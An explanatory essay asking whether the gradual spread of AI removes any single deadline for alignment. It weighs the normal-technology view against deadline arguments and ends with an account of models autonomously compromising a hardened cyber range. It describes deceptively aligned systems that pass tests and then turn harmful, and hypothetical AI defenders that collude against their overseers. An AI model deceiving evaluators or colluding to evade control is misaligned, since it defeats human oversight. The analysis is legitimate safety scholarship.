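# Does the gradual spread of AI mean there is no single deadline for alignment?

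## The deadline argument and the reply from gradual diffusion

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including highly capable ones, reliably act as their developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something its makers did not intend. In one harmless case, a program meant to win a boat race in a video game learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish line. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person with bad intentions directs the system, and from accidents, in which the system does not work as designed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment more broadly, to include behavior that conflicts with human values.

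Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems, and that on the current path AI systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They disagree about how much depends on fixing this before AI gets much stronger.

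### Why alignment might have a deadline

The argument for a deadline is that AI capability is rising, and past some level a misaligned system could do harm from which humanity would never recover. Working out how to align a system that strong takes time, so researchers must finish the work before anyone runs one. The argument also depends on an often unstated assumption that somebody will run such a system whether or not alignment is ready.

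Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the starkest version of the deadline argument in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped found. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do.) He grants that engineers can learn a great deal from weak systems, because everyone survives the mistakes. But the first time they switch on a system strong enough to kill everyone, which he calls the "first critical try", a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. His examples of such systems include one that could get onto the internet without permission and pay a stranger to mix the ingredients of microscopic machinery, and one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AI that carried out one enormous engineering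 task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

Yudkowsky treats the shortage of time as a separate difficulty from having only one try. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader holds back, that only delays the danger. He thinks meeting a deadline would be a grave challenge by historical standards even with unlimited safe retries, and so would succeeding on a single try even with unlimited time. If AI does spread gradually, the slow spread would give people more time, and survivable early failures would give them more tries.

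The deadline argument depends heavily on the word "irrecoverable". If the worst a misaligned system could do were a disaster on the scale of a financial crash, there would be no deadline. Alignment research that came a year late would do less good, perhaps much less, but it would still be worth having.

### Date, capability level and point of no return

People use "deadline" here for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

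One kind of deadline is a calendar date. In the joint statement in Asterisk, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. Seven months earlier, they had given 2028, 2031 and 2031. These dates are forecasts, so they move whenever the forecasters change their minds or the pace of research changes.

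A deadline can also be a capability level, reached when a system can first do a particular thing, whatever the year. Yudkowsky's "dangerous" level of intelligence is a vague example. Toner (2026), discussing the confusion around the term AGI, advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why, and suggests fully automated AI research as a candidate. A worldwide pause in AI development would delay the calendar date without changing the capability level.

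The last is the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can avert a bad outcome, even if the harm comes later. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, places it at the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. That could come years before any machine holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still in its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build their own, and too little time remains to talk them out of it. In another, there are only weak and narrow AIs, but they are used throughout the economy and earn so much money that any attempt to slow down meets overwhelming political opposition, and safety researchers wish they had started earlier. Kokotajlo adds that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, in which case no single day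 would mark its loss.

A capability level matters as a deadline only if crossing it with a misaligned system is a point of no return, after which people cannot put things right. A calendar date matters only as a guess about when that point will come. To show that alignment has no deadline, a critic therefore has to argue that repair never becomes impossible, or that a misaligned system would not make it so. Arguing that powerful AI is further off than people think does little to show this, because a deadline in 2060 is still a deadline. Pointing out that nobody knows the date doesn't help either, since a deadline can exist without anyone knowing when it falls.

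### From invention to diffusion

The reply to the deadline argument starts from the difference between a capability existing and society depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides the process that leads from one to the other into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that let AI do more. Innovation is using those methods to make products. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads and deepens, sometimes with changes to laws, habits and how firms are organized. Deployment, which means making a system available for use, comes between the product and its adoption.

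Home internet access in the 1990s went through these stages slowly enough to observe. Engineers had invented the modem and the network long before. An internet provider deployed dial-up service in a town when it started taking customers there. A family might have adopted it several years later, once computer prices had fallen and someone in the house had tried the internet at work or at a friend's. They used it little at first because the connection was slow and costly and there were few websites. Diffusion followed as more households spent more hours online and shops and banks began to assume that their customers had internet access.

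In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". They concede that a new AI capability, unlike dial-up, can reach every user on the day of its release, so people no longer have years of gradual deployment in which to get used to it. But people still need time to change how they work, and organizations need longer.

Deployment can also be internal, which the dial-up example does not show. A company that uses its newest model for its own research has deployed it, possibly for something important, even though no customer has seen the model and diffusion has hardly begun.

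A takeoff is the rise in AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it, regardless of how widely people use the technology. Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows past trends, with no single project getting far ahead of all the others. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Barnett's example is a family of image generators that went from poor black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones by late 2018, through many small improvements. Takeoff and diffusion can also happen at different speeds. Capability could jump overnight while hospitals and banks took twenty years to use it, or it could climb smoothly while everyone adopted each new version within a week.

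### The reply in four premises

With these terms in place, the reply goes as follows.

1. AI does harm through use, not development. A model that nobody runs injures no one.
2. Consequential use spreads slowly. Institutions are late to hand over the decisions in which an error could do great damage.
3. People notice failures and repair them before worse ones come.
4. No step along the way is irreversible.

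From these the critic infers that there is no date by which alignment must be done.

If AI can do harm only when it is used, and serious use arrives slowly, then the world meets dangerous AI a little at a time. If people also repair what goes wrong at each stage, they have some reason to believe that they will never take a step they cannot take back. Accepting that last claim nearly commits a person to the conclusion that there is no single deadline, but someone who rejects it can accept the rest of the argument and still believe in one.

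This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody has published it as four premises and an inference. The writers who come closest belong to two camps that agree on less than one might expect.

The first camp holds the normal-technology view, Narayanan and Kapoor's position that people should understand and govern AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They assert premises 1 and 2 outright, though in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they trace risks "primarily" to deployment, which is slightly weaker than premise 1. They also predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They support premise 3 with the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or steals. They write that its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once, and that no organization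 would trust such a machine with anything bigger.

Kapoor and Narayanan are less explicit about premise 4. They come closest to addressing it in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), which rejects "the idea of a critical point in AI development" beyond which humanity could not stay in control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which people grant or withhold when they design the system's surroundings. This is an argument against the existence of a dangerous capability level, but it does not show that people could always take power back after years of handing it over. The worry behind gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the work, is that they could not. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, might bring some sudden effects. Narayanan keeps this condition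 in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), saying that the framework holds unless and until such a discontinuity arrives.

The reconstruction also joins two arguments that Narayanan and Kapoor keep largely separate. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, slow diffusion is mainly their argument about the economy. Their argument about safety is mainly that people can control AI systems without aligning them, through measures such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also make alignment only one part of a broad set of defenses. If they are right about control, alignment has no deadline because avoiding catastrophe does not depend on finishing it, and this could be true even if AI spread very fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique by AI Futures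 Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, attacks six theses, only one of which is about slow diffusion. The six include the claims that control is enough without alignment and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

The second camp expects a continuous takeoff and relies mainly on premise 3. Barnett argues that if each system is only a little stronger than the last, developers can deal with misbehaving systems as they appear, and a failure will look more like a bad product launch than a sudden takeover of the world. OpenAI reasons similarly. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it releases them in steps so that experience with each can make the next one safer. Neither argument depends on premise 1 or premise 2. Barnett says that how long a takeoff takes matters less than whether one project pulls far ahead of the others, and OpenAI expects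 transformative effects to begin within a few years. This camp offers little support for premise 4. OpenAI's own list of possible failures includes an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects gradual progress but disagrees with much of the reply. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, an answer to Yudkowsky, he denies that there is a sharp threshold at which AI becomes able to improve itself, and he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures. But he accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He thinks AI could well disempower humanity irreversibly. He also thinks AI will probably take years to go from having large effects to making the world unrecognizable, with a real chance that it takes only months. He worries that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment,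 so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He therefore rejects premises 2 and 4 and accepts only part of premise 3.

The two camps also rely on different claims about diffusion. In Christiano's picture, as *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* summarizes it, each small advance is widely used in the economy before the next one builds on it. Narayanan and Kapoor need important uses to lag far behind the advances. A critic who wants to keep all four premises has to hold that AI will be used widely enough for its failures to show, but not yet where a failure would be fatal. That may be possible, since a system can write emails for millions of people long before it runs a power grid, but it depends on failures in the small tasks resembling failures in the large ones.

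Later sections examine each premise and then the inference, which needs a separate test because even if the danger rises smoothly, with no point of no return, each month of delay in alignment research could still do serious harm.

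## The normal-technology account of how AI risk builds up

The normal-technology view takes its name from an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI's largest effects, good and bad, to take decades, because something slows the technology at every stage between the invention of a new method and the social changes it brings. Their argument about safety is largely separate from this one and rests mostly on control.

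### What slows each stage

In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan follows one example through the stages. Large language models are the method, and an AI code editor is a product that uses them. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. The last stage is adaptation, illustrated by extreme personalization.

Methods can improve fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor picture them as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task. Machine learning was one rung, because programmers could supply examples instead of working out the logic of every task. Costly hardware also limits progress in methods, as does researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, which kept neural networks on the margins for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods may improve suddenly, and they think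 the rest of their argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit.

Turning a method into a product takes longer, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of games against itself to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, since a better car could drive in harder conditions and collect better data for the next version. But each round had to be small enough to be safe, so the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in one sector after another. Test scores don't show how slow this process is. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the legal work that matters most, such as preparing a filing, can't be graded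 against an answer key.

Safety also slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the delay largely on failures that testing doesn't reveal. Their main example is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In testing, its predictions could therefore rely partly on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. In hospitals, a warning is useful only before the doctor acts,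 when there is no prescription for the model to use.

This example shows why a careful hospital would wait, but many hospitals had not waited. The 2021 evaluation that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites for these failures describes the model as "widely implemented" in its title. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious, yet they used an unreliable system for a deadly condition, and researchers found the flaw afterwards. This is better evidence that people eventually catch failures than that they wait until a system is safe before using it.

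Electricity is the standard example of diffusion. The economic historian Paul David found that its benefits hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained. People disagree about how closely AI is following this pattern. Even if AI follows it exactly, David's finding is about benefits. Harms could come sooner, since faulty wiring could burn down a factory in the first week after it switched to electricity.

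### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their safety argument by distinguishing a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. A model that can plan a bank transfer flawlessly still can't make one if nobody has given it access to the account.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis, people would lose control of AI in two steps. Rising capability would give AI systems more and more power, and systems with that much power would then escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably rise indefinitely, which leaves two places to intervene. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment to keep a powerful system from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor instead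 try to keep capable systems from gaining that power.

Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their tools for controlling AI from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, security engineers give each program only the access its task requires. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a set threshold. Regulators added circuit breakers to stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Auditors can check a system before and after its release, designers can make its actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose out to a less careful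 rival. They expect oversight to take up a growing share of human work and think the market will drive most of this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

Limiting the power people grant to an AI system would protect them much less if the system could break into accounts or talk its way into them. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by predicting that AI will far outperform humans, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. They expect it to have no meaningful advantage over trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, and that skilled teams with simple tools are already near the limit of accuracy. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because the people who hold the passwords and read the monitoring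 reports can be persuaded.

Narayanan still presents the view in terms of capability and power, judging by the title of an October interview, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

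### Why unsafe systems should fail early

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a robot that steals paperclips illustrates a general claim that organizations trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has done well at less critical ones. If a system takes orders too literally or lacks common sense, people should therefore notice while its errors still do little harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers some evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and leads the industry in safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its license, fell behind and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped decide which companies succeeded. They give social media as a counterexample. Critics have blamed its recommendation algorithms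 for many social ills, yet neither the market nor regulators have penalized the companies much. Early failures protect the public when they are visible and can be traced to the system. A car crash is easy to trace to a faulty product, whereas researchers still argue about how recommendation algorithms affect people.

Deception is therefore the hard case. A deceptively aligned system would behave well in tests and early use, then turn harmful once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for deception. They can also examine the model's internals, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and add defenses outside the model, so that deception missed by one check can still be caught by another. People who fear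 superintelligence reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would defeat all of these defenses.

Deception could still have a deadline even if it is an engineering problem. Engineers had to make heat shields work before the first astronaut came home. The argument from early failure also depends on the argument about detection. If a system can tell small jobs from large ones without anyone being able to detect it, a spotless record in small jobs shows only how it behaves when little is at stake.

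The AI Futures Project objects that companies are far less careful than the argument assumes. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, declared itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the group describes as untested. The stakes were fairly low and people noticed the failure within hours, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The response fits their account less well. They expect bad behavior to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign, but Grok's operators took it down briefly and then put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. At about the same time, the group says, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's maker.

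### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly describing a future that is still open, and more observation would not help much.

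Narayanan and Kapoor put the "paperclip maximizer" in this class. In that thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the resources humanity needs to survive. Whether anything like this could happen depends on assumptions about how developers will build AI systems, and researchers can investigate those assumptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on estimates of such risks. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies a loss by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing *U* counts the same as a certain loss of 0.1 × *U*. They object that nobody estimating AI risk has a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or an exact model, as poker players do, so the estimates are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. They want governments instead to fund research that narrows the uncertainty and to prefer policies that do some good,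 or at least no harm, whichever view of AI is right.

The AI Futures Project thinks the category is incoherent, because forecasts of nuclear war are personal judgments too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Elsewhere, two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid. The group adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, and nobody has an exact model of that either.

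Its other objection is that setting speculative risks aside is dangerous even if "speculative" is a meaningful category. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two attitudes to the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others pointed out that this prediction relied on several unproven assumptions and that the world usually doesn't change very quickly. By the time the assumptions had proved correct, it was late to start preparing.

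The AI Futures Project admits that it is inferring the advice to set such risks aside, since Narayanan and Kapoor never give it explicitly. Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for more research on risk and for early warning systems. The coronavirus example still exposes a gap in their position, because research helps only if it finishes in time to act. The same is true of their own example, the asteroid YR4, which was a speculative risk with an exact date. If it had been on a collision course, any mission to deflect it would have had to leave well before 2032. Astronomers also knew what to measure, whereas researchers have no comparable way to measure alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves agreed, in the joint statement in Asterisk, that tests often miss misalignment.

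### What follows from slow diffusion alone

Five months after the essay, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separated their economic argument about slow diffusion from their safety argument about control. They wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They added that the two arguments overlap so little that a person can coherently accept either one and reject the other.

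The economic argument alone does not show that alignment has no deadline. Suppose hospitals, banks and factories take thirty years to make full use of AI, but in the fifth year one company runs a misaligned system that is more capable than its staff, and the company's controls fail to contain it. The deadline in that case was the day the company started the system, however slowly other organizations were adopting AI.

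Reliable control, by contrast, would remove the deadline even if every firm adopted each new model within a week. Many people might quickly lose their jobs, but a misaligned system would never get the power to do irrecoverable harm. So slow diffusion isn't enough to show that there is no deadline, and it isn't necessary if control is reliable.

The gradual spread of AI makes control easier. Every cautious institution withholds power from AI systems for a while, and engineers get years of practice with systems too weak to do much damage. This is the basis for the guide's claim that the long path from capability to impact gives people many chances to intervene, so they need not worry as much about how fast capability grows. But those chances help only if the interventions would work on the system in question.

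The AI Futures Project also doubts that the slow institutions are the ones that matter. In its scenario, the important early users are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs its own study.

### Whether control can do without alignment

If the safety argument depends on control, it also depends on how long control lasts as AI improves. The AI Futures Project thinks control is valuable in the early stages, when AI is close to human level, but doesn't believe it can be permanent. In the branch of *AI 2027* in which humanity survives, a mediocre control system gives people some of the time they need.

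To explain why, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the people who might attack a computer into the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everybody else. A good password is enough to stop everybody else, but nothing stops the Mossad. Ordinary computer security can assume that the spam filter is not working against its owner, that attackers have limited resources, and that the legal order will survive the attack. An intelligence agency can assume none of this, which is why it cares so much whether its own staff are loyal. The AI Futures Project thinks a hostile superintelligence would be an opponent like the Mossad, and that the sensible plan is to avoid creating one. It doesn't expect AI defenders to help if they are also misaligned. In its scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other ignore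 their orders and make a deal.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this critique, which they attribute to the *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, "mostly talks past us". They give examples of the mismatch rather than a point-by-point answer. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as the crux, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better technical design can't remove them. Alexander also argues that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected biology as the measure of human ability, because what people can do depends on their tools, including AI. Better AI therefore often raises human ability too.

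This explains why they don't expect to face anything like the Mossad, but it gives no reason to think that control would hold if they did. The reply also assumes that people can trust the AI tools meant to help them keep up with the AI they are controlling, and some of those tools may be misaligned in the same way.

The joint statement in Asterisk shows how narrow the remaining disagreement is. Its authors all advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and never giving one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also agree that alignment should not be the last line of defense. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that other controls will help manage weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If they are right, the deadline for alignment is the capability level at which those controls stop working. Both camps think people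 can survive late alignment below that level.

The AI Futures Project does not believe control over AI can last, so it has tried to postpone the deadline. Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to the group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a verified agreement between the US and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would slow research, require more transparency from AI labs and spread power across more companies and countries. So even the people most convinced that there is a deadline think governments could postpone it by years.

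### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that build resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. They want the main defenses against both misalignment and misuse to lie outside the model, in better computer security and better protected infrastructure. They oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, partly because it creates single points of failure. There was a similar weakness when most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows, because one worm could attack them all.

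The journalist Derek Thompson calls the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI and finds it persuasive on the economy, but he asks what happens if it is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that an attacker, unlike a company, does not have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. Their case about misuse therefore rests on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

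Thompson thinks the danger justifies "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan identify three marks of such action: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They do not rule it out, but they demand a stronger justification the more of these marks a measure has. They also doubt that restrictions would work for long, because AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and they estimate that the best models are a few months ahead of those available to everybody.

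In their telling, resilience has worked before. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing repairs, and nobody restricted access to computers. They admit that this period was rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They think governments have neglected such work because it takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few companies on its own.

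Resilience as they describe it brings back a kind of deadline. If restrictions delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, they write, it is urgent to strengthen defenses before those capabilities become widely available. Each new capability would then start a race between the people repairing hospitals' computers and the people attacking them. Losing one of these races could do great harm, but a society that recovers can try to do better in the next. Resilience helps much less against a disaster from which nobody recovers.

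Some kinds of resilience also carry risks. The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay cautiously recommends promoting competition through the open release of models, but concedes that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI more widely would help governments react to a shock. It asks whether a state could more easily cut off terrorists' money if there were a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies.

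### Recursive self-improvement and the view since 2025

The original essay gives recursive self-improvement only a few sentences. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would gradually do more of AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement arrived. The publisher O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual patterns of diffusion. In their September 2025 guide, he and Kapoor repeat that their framework would survive it. But they concede in a footnote that "our whole thesis might be wrong" and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Elsewhere in the guide, they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, not just slightly.

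Two months later, in Asterisk, they went further and agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. By July 2026 Narayanan had moved the exception from a footnote into his main claim, although he told his audience of machine-learning researchers that it did not worry him much.

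In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organization, STABL, and described its outlook in four theses. They expect advanced AI to transform society. They expect the pace of that change to be limited more by how fast people and organizations adapt than by progress in capability. They regard institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. And they favor a broad portfolio of defenses in which alignment is only one part and resilience, now the most neglected part, becomes central. The last thesis is close to the 2025 essay's position, which valued alignment for reducing harmful output but never relied on it to prevent a catastrophe.

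They have changed more in how much attention they pay to self-improvement. The first item on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress toward it. Kapoor and colleagues think AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, so they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and asked experts to review the papers. The reviewers rejected them. The organization plans to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models to get early warning if the result changes. Fully automated AI research is also the milestone that Toner suggested to people who predict a sudden break. The best-known opponents of the idea of a critical point are now watching for the same event as its supporters, though they still expect that obstacles in the outside world would reduce the event's effects.

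## Dangers that do not wait for wide adoption

Premise 1 of the reply is that AI does harm through use, not development, which is hard to deny if taken literally. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor drop the "primarily" of their earlier essay and write that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But a person who runs a model once is using it, and a company that runs a model only on its own computers has deployed it. Slow diffusion protects people only from harm that requires wide use, so the critic needs a stronger premise than this literal one.

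One way to test the stronger version is to ask, for each danger, how many people or organizations must adopt AI before it can happen. Some dangers arise only when many institutions rely on the technology, but others can come from a single malicious user or a single laboratory running its own system.

### Harm that needs many users

A flawed tool for predicting sepsis harms patients only in hospitals that use it. The same goes for a model that wrongly refuses loans or sends ambulances to the wrong address. A misaligned system likewise can't direct planes from a control tower that hasn't installed it. The damage grows as more institutions adopt such systems, but institutions can be very slow to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor's example in the guide is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of failing to modernize are plain.

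Premise 1 is at its strongest here, but individuals adopt new technology much faster than institutions do. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. So did some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users, including "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot. None of this required institutions to reorganize first. Many people had also expected AI to be used to manipulate elections very soon, but in September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this had not happened. It is evidently hard to predict which harms will come quickly, even when people already have the technology.

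### What one attacker needs

A criminal who wants to use AI doesn't have to retrain staff or persuade a compliance department. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and they base their argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defense.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to the precedent of automated tools that have for years searched software for flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone can download free. These tools became a standard part of defense instead of mainly helping attackers, because defenders paid for much of their development and a company can examine its own systems more deeply than an outsider can. Kapoor and Narayanan see language models as an improvement on these tools, and doubt that they call for extraordinary measures. But they accept that AI might again upset the balance between attack and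 defense, as the first internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

Biological attacks face a different obstacle. AI may make information easier to find, but an attacker still needs materials, access to specialized equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. These requirements slow down a single attacker however good the model is, but they don't depend on diffusion, because they would be just as hard to meet whether or not hospitals and banks had adopted AI.

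Alignment also offers limited protection against misuse, because a model that does exactly what its user intends will help a user who intends harm. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests and add other safeguards, which help until an attacker removes them or finds another model. In cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download and modify perform about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

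### An unaided attack on a hardened network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the clearest evidence so far of what one user could do with such a model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attack and defense. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

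AISI told the models to gain full control of the company's research systems and gave them no help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

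Several conditions favored the models, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, has the fullest list:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the models will do for the public.
- Automated protection was running, but no security staff, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
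- A setup error let the models reach the inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important difference between Zero Energy and a real company. A typical run lasted well over half a day, long enough for an alert security team to notice and cut the connection. But other differences could make a real company easier to attack, since the range had no real employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. AISI also pointed out that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' results. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that a model can get through good static defenses by itself, for less than the price of a cheap phone. It is still unknown how well a model would do against defenders who respond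 to the attack.

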